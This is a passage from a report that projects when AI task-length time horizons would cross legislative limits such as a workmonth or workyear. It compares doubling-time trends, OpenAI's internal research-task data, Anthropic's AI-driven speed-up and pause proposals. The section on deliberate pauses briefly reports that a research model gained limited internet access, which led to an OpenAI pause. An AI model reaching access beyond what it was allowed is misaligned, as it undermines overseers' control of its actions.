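The forecast went wrong by assuming too slow a doubling time. To go from the 5 hours 20 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of December 2026, the horizon has to double every 6.1 months. Her 15-hour figure corresponds to a doubling time of about 9 months and her 40-hour figure to one of 4.5 months, so the 4-month trend was outside the range in which she placed most of her probability. Her allowance for a faster recent pace was small compared with the difference between the two trends. About two weeks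 later, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, with a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. From the same starting point, that rate gives about 45 hours at the end of 2026.

By 5 March she had changed her mind. METR's suite had 19 software tasks with an estimated length above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and she guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of 2026, if it could be measured. Going from 12 hours in early February to 100 hours at the end of December takes a doubling every 3.5 months, close to the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues later estimated.

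The revised forecast looks close. If the frontier was at 40 hours in early September and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 85 hours at the end of December and 100 hours in late January 2027. A one-month gap is well within the measurement uncertainty. Her 12-hour starting figure was noisy, as she said, so the revision's accuracy was partly luck. But she also used one new result to revise her estimate of the growth rate as well as the level, and the growth rate was the part of the January forecast that needed changing.

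Some forecasts made in 2025 were instead too fast. The 8-hour horizon that Greenblatt had thought plausible for August 2025 would have required doubling about every two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, a doubling time of a little over four months, and AI systems passed the workday mark half a year later than in his fast scenario. In the discussion of GPT-5's score that tdo began, one commenter noted that SWE-bench results were also behind the path in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress. The scenario had a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, and the best actual score was about 75%. These misses gave forecasters some reason to favour slower forecasts for 2026, but the slower forecasts turned out to be wrong.

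*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, but this has not happened so far. The frontier time horizon grew from 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 to about 40 hours with GPT-6 Astra, doubling every 4 months. The period covered by the prediction has a year left.

Predicting a single model's horizon from its other benchmark scores is easier because the model already exists. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) fitted a line relating combined benchmark scores to METR's horizons for 14 recent reasoning models. The fit was very tight, and Donahue used it to predict a horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos before METR had tested it. METR's result of at least 16 hours is consistent with that prediction, but because the result is only a lower bound, the prediction could have been accurate or much too low.

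A forecast of a related measure missed by more than any of these. Some researchers estimate a time horizon for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning, and it is much shorter than METR's. *Think Fast*, which used data from 2019 to April 2026, gave a median forecast that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a possible range of 8 minutes to an hour. That estimate is rough because Astra came close to the maximum score on the tasks, but even its lowest value is above the 2028 forecast, and the middle of the likely range is close to the *Think Fast* estimate for the end of the decade. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone.

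## Which limits are still ahead, and when would they be crossed?

At 50% success on METR's tasks, the limits still ahead are a workmonth (167 hours) and a workyear (2,000 hours). AI systems would reach them in May 2027 and July 2028 if the frontier time horizon keeps doubling every 4 months, or in November 2027 and December 2029 if it doubles every 7 months. More limits are still ahead under stricter readings. The frontier time horizon is probably close to a workday at 80% success on the same tasks, and it appears to be well under an hour on the research work that OpenAI's staff hand to AI agents.

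The table applies the crossing-date formula to three readings of a limit.

| Reading of the limit | Starting point | Limit | Doublings left | Fast trend | Slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, METR's tasks | 40 h, September 2026 | Workmonth | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| | | Workyear | 5.6 | July 2028 | December 2029 |
| 80% success, METR's tasks | 3.1 h, April 2026 | Workday | 1.4 | September 2026 | January 2027 |
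| | | Workweek | 3.7 | June 2027 | May 2028 |
| | | Workmonth | 5.8 | March 2028 | August 2029 |
| | | Workyear | 9.3 | May 2029 | September 2031 |
| 80% success, OpenAI's own research work | about 16 min, October 2026 | One hour | 1.9 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| | | Workday | 4.9 | May 2028 | August 2029 |
| | | Workweek | 7.2 | March 2029 | December 2030 |
| | | Workmonth | 9.3 | November 2029 | March 2032 |
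| | | Workyear | 12.9 | January 2031 | April 2034 |

### 50% success on METR's tasks

The 40-hour starting point is a round number, since Faisal reports only that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a work week. If the true horizon was 30 hours, the frontier would reach each of the two remaining limits 1.7 months later on the fast trend and 2.9 months later on the slow one.

The most recent growth estimate is a little quicker than the fast trend. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months, at which the frontier reaches a workmonth in April 2027 and a workyear in May 2028. Their 95% interval for the doubling time, 2.1 to 4.9 months, gives a range of January to July 2027 for the workmonth and about September 2027 to December 2028 for the workyear.

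Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, projected when AI systems would reach the same marks, for a study of whether companies will build software with AI agents instead of buying it. They fitted two trend lines to the Time Horizon 1.1 results, one starting in 2023 and the other in 2019, and extended both. The line from 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days and reaches a workweek around December 2026 and a workmonth around September 2027 (range April 2027 to February 2028). The line from 2019 reaches a workweek in November 2027 and a workmonth in November 2028.

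Malo and colleagues' workmonth date on the recent trend is four months later than the table's, although the growth rates are nearly the same. The gap arises mainly because the table starts from the record-holding model, while they start from a line through many models. They also left out every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, METR's reliability threshold for that suite. Their line therefore reaches a workweek three months after GPT-6 Astra did.

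Projecting from the record-holder can give dates that are too early, because its lead may come partly from luck or from tasks that happen to suit it, and its successor may then improve on it by less than the trend implies. A fitted line is steadier but falls behind when growth speeds up. Malo and colleagues tested this by fitting a line only to frontier models released before February 2025 and comparing it with the eight frontier models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the typical one had a horizon 3.6 times as long. Based on that test, the fitted dates are more likely to be too late than too early.

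Errors in the human completion times could instead make the crossings later. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), noisy task lengths probably inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models, which are close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. One correction would shorten these horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any figure from 0% to 60%. A 30% cut is about half a doubling, which delays each crossing by 2 months on the fast trend or 3.6 months on the slow one. The estimate applies to the suite METR was using in March 2026, and the longer tasks in the November suite should have reduced the problem.

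### 80% success on METR's tasks

The latest 80% horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 is 3.1 hours, for a model released in April 2026. Malo and colleagues put the same model's 50% horizon at 17.4 hours. That is above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement and consistent with the "at least 16 hours" METR published for Claude Mythos Preview.

From that starting point, the fast trend crosses the eight-hour workday limit in September 2026 and the slow trend in January 2027, so the frontier may already have passed it at 80% success. GPT-6 Astra gives a rough check. If the ratio between its two horizons is the same as for the April model (5.6 to 1), its 80% horizon is about 7 hours. The ratios of 4 to 6 that Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models would put it between 6.7 and 10 hours, and the ratio of about 11 for Claude Opus 4.6 would put it below 4 hours. Whether Astra is over the limit therefore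 depends on which ratio applies to it.

The projected dates also depend heavily on the starting model. A legislator who started from Opus 4.6, with an 80% horizon of about 1.1 hours in February 2026, would have expected the workday crossing in January 2027 on the fast trend and October 2027 on the slow one. Starting from the April model instead makes those dates four and nine months earlier.

The 80% horizon has grown almost as fast as the 50% horizon over the past year. tdo listed GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes in August 2025, up from 20 minutes for the previous best models. Going from 25 minutes to 3.1 hours in eight months means doubling every 2.8 months. The change of suite probably explains some of that growth. If it raised GPT-5's 80% horizon by 55%, as it did the 50% horizon, the doubling time is 3.5 months.

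One commenter on that August 2025 post thought the 25-minute figure was strong evidence against the scenario *AI 2027*, whose curve put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter could not see how a model eight times better than GPT-5 on this measure would appear that year, and a model 7.4 times better appeared in April 2026.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. If so, requiring a higher success rate would only delay a crossing. The curve that links horizons at different success rates implies a 99% horizon of only about 3 minutes for the April model. An eight-hour limit at 99% success would then be about seven doublings away from April 2026, and would be crossed in August 2028 on the fast trend and around the middle of 2030 on the slow one. These dates are much less reliable than the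 others, because METR declines to report a 99% horizon for lack of suitable tasks.

Malo and colleagues again project later dates than the table does. Their two fits put the workmonth at 80% success between September 2028 and August 2030, compared with March 2028 and August 2029 in the table. They put the workyear between January 2030 and August 2032. Their rule for leaving out models excludes the one with the 3.1-hour figure, so their lines start lower.

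METR's note on modelling gives a reason to expect earlier dates. Noise in human times inflates the strongest models' 50% horizons but tends to lower their 80% horizons, so the true gap between the two may be smaller than it looks. However, most recent models' 80% horizons fall when METR leaves out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, which would push the dates later. METR gives no figure that combines the two corrections.

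### Success on work inside AI companies

A legislature may care less about METR's self-contained tasks than about the work people give to agents, and AI companies have begun to publish figures about that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers how the company's researchers use coding agents and how much code and how many experiments result.

OpenAI grouped delegated research tasks by how long a person would need and estimated what share the agents completed without human help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

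The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

OpenAI cautions that its researchers changed which tasks they delegated between March and October, so better choices may explain part of the improvement. This effect could be large because success rates differ widely between kinds of work. If agents did only inference code and monitoring, and their ability never changed, moving 43% of all tasks from inference code to monitoring would raise the average success rate by 23 percentage points, as much as the whole rise in the two-to-four-hour band. Researchers probably did not shift their tasks that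 much, but nobody can separate the effect of task choice from gains in ability without the task mix for each month.

The change in mix could also hide some progress. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that between January and August 2026, OpenAI researchers were assigning agents more complex and longer-running tasks. If the tasks within a band became harder, a constant success rate would mean the agents had improved.

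Whether human help counts as failure also makes a large difference. In the data that Help Net Security describes, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, so the success rate more than doubles if tasks that needed help count as successes. If the same held in October, the 35% would become more than 70%. A law could reasonably take either view, depending on whether it aims at agents that work unsupervised or at agents that make people much more productive.

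OpenAI reports success rates for bands of task length, which can be converted into a rough time horizon with METR's formula. The conversion places each success rate at the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours) and finds the S-shaped curve that passes through both points. For October, this gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Because of rounding in the published percentages alone, the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 13 to 20 minutes. The estimate also depends on the curve holding for tasks much shorter than those in the two bands.

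Naam arrived at a similar figure. He estimated that the frontier's 80% horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Dividing gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The Google data come from its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. Starting from 9 minutes instead of 16 would delay each crossing by 3.3 months on the fast trend and 5.8 months on the slow one.

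On this reading, the formula may put the one-hour crossing too late. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length below 30 minutes, so an agent with a 16-minute horizon could reach 30 minutes with only a small gain in ability. But they studied METR's tasks, and research work may not follow the same pattern.

OpenAI's figures also give a rough growth rate. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled about every 5 months, which is between the fast and slow trends. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months, which agrees with the slow growth that Naam found. If the 80% horizon is growing that slowly, the dates in the last five rows of the table are too early, even on the slow trend. But rounding could shift either 80% estimate by three or four minutes, which would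 greatly change that growth rate.

The 50% figure deserves more weight because it lies close to the bands that OpenAI measured. Starting from 2.2 hours in October 2026, the 50% time horizon on OpenAI's work would reach a workday in May 2027 on the fast trend or November 2027 on the slow one. It would reach a workweek in February 2028 on the fast trend or March 2029 on the slow one.

### Disputes over the gap

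Naam concludes that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do at work. He also finds that the horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times OpenAI's internal horizons and 114 times Google's. He lists three objections from critics, each of which can be roughly checked against the published numbers.

Critics say the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong basis for Naam's estimates of METR-style horizons, and METR's own figures support this objection. The 80% horizon would have had to double about every seven weeks to grow from 3.1 hours in April to 26.7 hours on 1 September. The fast trend gives about 7 hours instead, which is 35 times Naam's implied figure for OpenAI rather than 133 times. That is close to the 33-fold gap Naam found when he compared OpenAI's horizon with an estimate for the same model. The objection therefore removes the most extreme ratio but leaves a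 large gap.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so that internal data from those two companies understate the frontier. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has published less detail. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure cannot be converted into a horizon. A lead by Anthropic also cannot explain the gap within OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks, but agents at OpenAI had a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in the month after its launch.

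The third objection is that some tasks may be impossible. If a researcher asks an agent to fix something no one could fix, or leaves out information it needs, the agent fails whatever its ability. Such failures lower the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon, because they use up part of the 20% failure rate that an 80% horizon allows. If one task in ten at OpenAI was impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be about 26 minutes instead of 16. If one in five was, it would be about 44 minutes. This is a strong objection to using the 80% figure as a measure of ability, but correcting for it closes only a small part of the gap.

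METR and OpenAI may count hours differently, which could explain more of the gap between their figures. METR's human times come from newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as regular staff in METR's own comparison. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their projects well, its 2.2 hours could correspond to 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale, and the top of that range matches Astra's horizon. Both sets of figures could therefore be right at 50% success, though the ratio comes from one comparison on METR's own code and may not apply to OpenAI's research.

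METR's work also gives reason to expect some gap. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR has measured horizons in other fields and found similar exponential trends at different levels. These similar trends are the best argument for applying the same doubling times to company work, although OpenAI's 80% figures do not yet support doing so.

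Agents with an 80% horizon of a few minutes can still be very useful to an expert who checks their work. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day in October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users' spending at up to $23,000 a day. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, adding together the time of agents that worked in parallel. A lawmaker could easily mistake this running time for a time horizon of nearly six workdays.

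### The reading compared with the doubling time

The crossing date often depends more on how a limit is interpreted than on the doubling time. If a workmonth limit means 50% success on METR's tasks, the fast trend crosses it in May 2027 and the slow trend crosses it six months later. Requiring 80% success on the same tasks delays the fast-trend crossing by ten months, to March 2028. Requiring 80% success on OpenAI's research work delays it by two and a half years, to November 2029.

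AI systems passed the workday limit in February 2026 at 50% success on METR's tasks, and on the fast trend they would pass it at 80% in September 2026. On OpenAI's work tasks, they would pass it at 50% success in May 2027 and at 80% in May 2028. These dates span 27 months, even though the projections all use the same growth rate.

The size of these shifts depends on the starting horizons. Forty hours is 150 times as long as 16 minutes, or 7.2 doublings, so switching between those readings moves the crossing date by 29 months on the fast trend and 51 on the slow one. Changing the doubling time from 4 months to 7 adds 3 months for each remaining doubling. With two doublings left, the choice of trend moves the date by only six months. With about ten left, it moves the date by about 30 months, roughly as much as the choice between the two readings does on the fast trend.

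A drafter who wants a limit to apply within the next few years should therefore spend more effort on the definition than on forecasting growth. For a distant limit, such as a workyear on company work, both matter, because the slow trend reaches it more than three years after the fast trend.

### Tasks that need judgment

The formula cannot give a date for work that depends on judgment, because such work has no starting horizon. In METR's November tests, the models fell short on two kinds of this work, designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments.

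METR (2026) had already used a test of this kind in its September review of Claude Opus 5.5 before release. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and a time horizon on checkable software tasks alone could not show that. It had ten business days of access and set the model five tasks. One was a budget version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which has an easily measured result. Another used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

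METR cannot fit a time horizon without some successes, and Newsroom America reported that the evaluation designs had none. The horizon could therefore be anywhere below the length of the shortest task, so we cannot use a doubling time to estimate when it would cross a limit. The test with arguments does not give a time horizon either, because it measures how well a model's ratings agree with people's, and that agreement does not correspond to any number of hours.

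Epoch AI's employee standard also gives no starting horizon, because none of the models Hong tested met it, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. A law could adopt such a standard as its limit, and for now every tested model would be below it. But legislators would have no trend for estimating how long that would last.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's more creative evaluations, according to Newsroom America. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thought much more work was needed to understand them fully.

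The evidence on change is limited and comes from interviews. OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that were discussed in the interviews. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two and a half months later, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

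## How do the dates change if growth stalls, slows or speeds up?

A change in the pace of growth moves the dates for distant limits much more than the dates for nearby ones. At 50% success on METR's tasks, a frontier time horizon that keeps doubling every 4 months reaches a workmonth in May 2027 and a workyear in July 2028. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, those dates become June 2027 and September 2029. If growth stops, AI systems never cross either limit. If the whole frontier speeds up as much as METR thinks Anthropic did over the past year, the dates become January 2027 and August 2027.

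### Plateau, slowdown and acceleration

If time horizons plateau, systems already over a limit stay over it, and no system reaches the limits above the frontier. If growth had ended with GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, no system would ever reach the workmonth or workyear limits at 50% success, or a workweek limit at 80%. It is unclear whether a workday limit at 80% would apply, because estimates of Astra's 80% horizon range from under 4 hours to 10 hours.

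Lawmakers would struggle to recognise a plateau in its first months. About five months passed between Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, so six months without a new record would be only slightly longer than an ordinary gap. A company could also keep improving models it does not release.

In a slowdown each doubling takes longer than the last, and in an acceleration each takes less time. The simplest way to describe both is to suppose that every doubling lasts q times as long as the one before. If the first takes D months, the second takes Dq and the third Dq², so n doublings take

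D + Dq + Dq² + … + Dq^(n−1) = D(q^n − 1)/(q − 1)

months. When q is exactly 1, every doubling takes D months and the total is n × D.

Going from one hour to a 40-hour workweek takes 5.3 doublings, or 21 months if each takes 4 months. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 1.2 times as long as the one before (q = 1.2), the total is 4 × (1.2^5.3 − 1)/0.2, or about 33 months. If each later one takes 0.9 times as long (q = 0.9), the total is about 17 months.

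When q is above 1, the total time has no upper bound. AI systems still cross every limit eventually, but the waits become long. At q = 1.2 and a first doubling of 4 months, the tenth doubling takes 21 months.

When q is below 1, q^n shrinks towards zero and the total time can never exceed D/(1 − q). For a first doubling of 4 months and q = 0.9, the horizon would pass every limit, however large, within 40 months if the pattern held. Some physical or practical constraint would break the pattern before then. While it lasted, raising a limit would delay the crossing only slightly. With these numbers and a start in September 2026, doubling a workyear limit to 4,000 hours would add only about two months.

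The next table applies the formula to the two limits that remain at 50% success on METR's tasks. It starts from Astra's 40 hours in September 2026 and assumes that the next doubling takes 4 months.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Workmonth | Workyear |
|---|---|---|
| 50% longer (q = 1.5) | July 2027 | July 2032 |
| 20% longer (q = 1.2) | June 2027 | September 2029 |
| The same (q = 1) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
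| 10% shorter (q = 0.9) | April 2027 | March 2028 |
| 20% shorter (q = 0.8) | April 2027 | November 2027 |

The workmonth is two doublings away, so its date moves by about three months across the table. The workyear date moves by more than four and a half years. Limits on everyday company work are even further off, so their dates are more sensitive to changes in growth. At 80% success on OpenAI's own research work, a workweek is 7.2 doublings away, and the crossing date moves from March 2029 at a constant pace to May 2031 at q = 1.2 or July 2028 at q = 0.9.

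### Why METR does not fit a curve that levels off

Growth in many technologies follows a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. METR considered fitting one to its time horizons but decided against it because it has seen no sign of the exponential growth slowing down. According to METR, when only the early part of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

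The data only weakly constrain a ceiling. On a logistic curve with ceiling K, the growth rate at horizon H equals the initial rate multiplied by (1 − H/K). Suppose the ceiling is 400 hours, which lies between a workmonth and a workyear. At 40 hours, growth would still run at 90% of its initial rate, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would have lengthened to 4. The 95% interval in METR's November update is far too wide to distinguish these doubling times. The slowdown would become obvious only near the ceiling, since growth would still run at half its initial rate at 200 hours.

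METR's argument is therefore a good reason not to forecast from a fitted ceiling, but it does not rule out a ceiling. With a ceiling of 400 hours, the frontier would still reach a workmonth in late June 2027, six weeks later than on the fast trend, but it would never reach a workyear.

In its original study, METR also compared an exponential trend with a straight line and with a hyperbolic curve, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. In the simplest hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half as long as the last (q = 0.5). The exponential fitted much better than either alternative, but the comparison only used models released up to March 2025, so it cannot show whether growth has accelerated since.

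### A slowdown in computing power

The most detailed case for a slowdown is in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). Whitfill, Snodin and Becker observed that the time horizon and the computing power used for research and development had each grown at a steady exponential rate up to 2025. They then built a model in which compute drives the horizon.

The first equation is Y = F(A × C), where Y is the 50% horizon, C is the compute used to train a model, and A measures how efficiently algorithms use that compute. A new method that needs half as much compute for the same result doubles A. F is some function that turns A × C, the "effective compute", into a horizon.

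The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so A ends up growing at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that A settles into this growth rate within months when compute is growing quickly.

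If training compute and experimental compute both grow in step with the total, the two equations combine into one:

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The factor γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. With γ at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95, the horizon grows at nearly the same rate as compute. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, which doubles the horizon's doubling time.

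This proportionality will hold in the future only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% when they replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have given the same training result. They did not regard the result as decisive, because the trend levelled off somewhat at the top and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

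The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which the press reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. As a result, the one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the one-month horizon at 80% arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Delays are longer for longer horizons and higher success rates because more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period. If γ declines with scale, as the levelling off suggests it might, the one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

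Progress in 2026 has already outpaced part of this forecast. Even the two-year delay would put the one-week horizon at least a year after GPT-6 Astra reached about a workweek. On the fast trend, the frontier also passes a workmonth in May 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute begins. A slowdown delays only the limits that AI systems have not reached when it starts. If compute growth halves at the start of 2028, the workmonth date does not change on the fast trend or on the slow trend, where it is November 2027. The workyear date moves from July 2028 to February 2029 on the fast trend, and from December 2029 to December 2031 on the slow trend.

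Events in 2026 also cast doubt on the model's assumption that compute for experiments, not researchers' labour, limits progress on algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But neither version allows AI systems to speed up research without more compute, and Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until that starts to happen. METR believes it may have started at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the company's speed-up. The model's input also includes experimental compute, so this finding does not fully test the model.

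The compute slowdown might also come later than OpenAI projected in 2025, because frontier companies' revenue is growing faster and more revenue pays for more compute. According to Todd (2026), *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate so far in 2026. Growth has sped up partly because Anthropic, which has grown about tenfold a year, makes up a larger share of the total. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast.

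### What deliberate pauses would do

Companies can also slow growth on purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, but added that progress would "still seem fast" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November he announced a delay to the company's next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay affects pretraining and lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026, *AI*).

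The effect on capabilities is probably tiny. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model and got a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland, whose forecasting group also produced *AI 2027*, thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing its research, so the postponed run can use whatever its researchers learn during the wait. On the fast trend, three days of growth lengthens the horizon by less than 2%, far less than METR could detect.

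OpenAI's pause was shorter but covered more of its work. From 20 September to 1 October 2026, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Even if the pause delayed every later record by the full 11 days, the fast trend would still cross the workmonth limit in May 2027.

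One company's pause may not affect the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI have each held the record several times since February 2025, so one can set the next record while the other pauses. If every company stopped all progress for six weeks, the workmonth date would move from May to late June 2027, which is an upper estimate of the delay from a six-week pause.

Amodei also wants a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, and they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Keeping the 14-day wait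 throughout would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The 37-day and 126-day delays are both longer than the waits, presumably because the wait applies again to each new model. They are still short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

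None of these estimates is in hours of task length, so any conversion is rough. A two-month delay is half a doubling on the fast trend, which would move the workmonth crossing from May to July 2027.

Lifland prefers limits on the compute that companies may use for AI research. The equations of Whitfill and colleagues suggest that if research compute stopped growing, the time horizon would keep growing, but more and more slowly, because the existing compute would still support experiments and better algorithms. Each doubling would eventually take longer than the last by a fixed ratio, as in a slowdown with q above 1. But the equations leave out AI systems that do research, whose contribution is the main reason to expect an acceleration.

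### Evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the strongest evidence for an acceleration. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's only compensation from Anthropic was free use of its models for the work.

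The main public measurement of the speed-up uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is a speed-up of about 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) on well-specified tasks. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

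The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster and weaken the finding. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies, in which case the industry-wide figure would understate progress.

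Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. It told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. Mowshowitz points out that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word that it saw none that would prevent further acceleration.

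Other evidence points the same way, with weaknesses of its own:

- Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that the extra code is as good as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.
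- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.
- Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, according to Cotra. Self-reports of this kind may be too high.

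When the Epoch index rises steadily, the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, so an index that rises twice as fast implies half the doubling time. The table applies different speed-ups to the 4-month doubling time, which matches METR's baseline period, and again starts from 40 hours in September 2026.

| Speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Doubling time | Workmonth | Workyear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
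| None | Fast trend | 4.0 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 1.3 | METR, low end | 3.1 months | March 2027 | February 2028 |
| 1.4 | METR, all developers | 2.9 months | February 2027 | January 2028 |
| 2 | METR, central | 2.0 months | January 2027 | August 2027 |
| 3 | METR, high end | 1.3 months | November 2026 | April 2027 |

The 1.4 row is arguably the best guide to a legal limit, because it covers the frontier across all companies, while the other METR rows cover only Anthropic's models. The last row already looks too fast for public models, since METR's 20 November update still estimated the time horizons of recent ones at about a workweek. The doubling time for METR's full horizon series is 3.6 months, between those in the first two rows.

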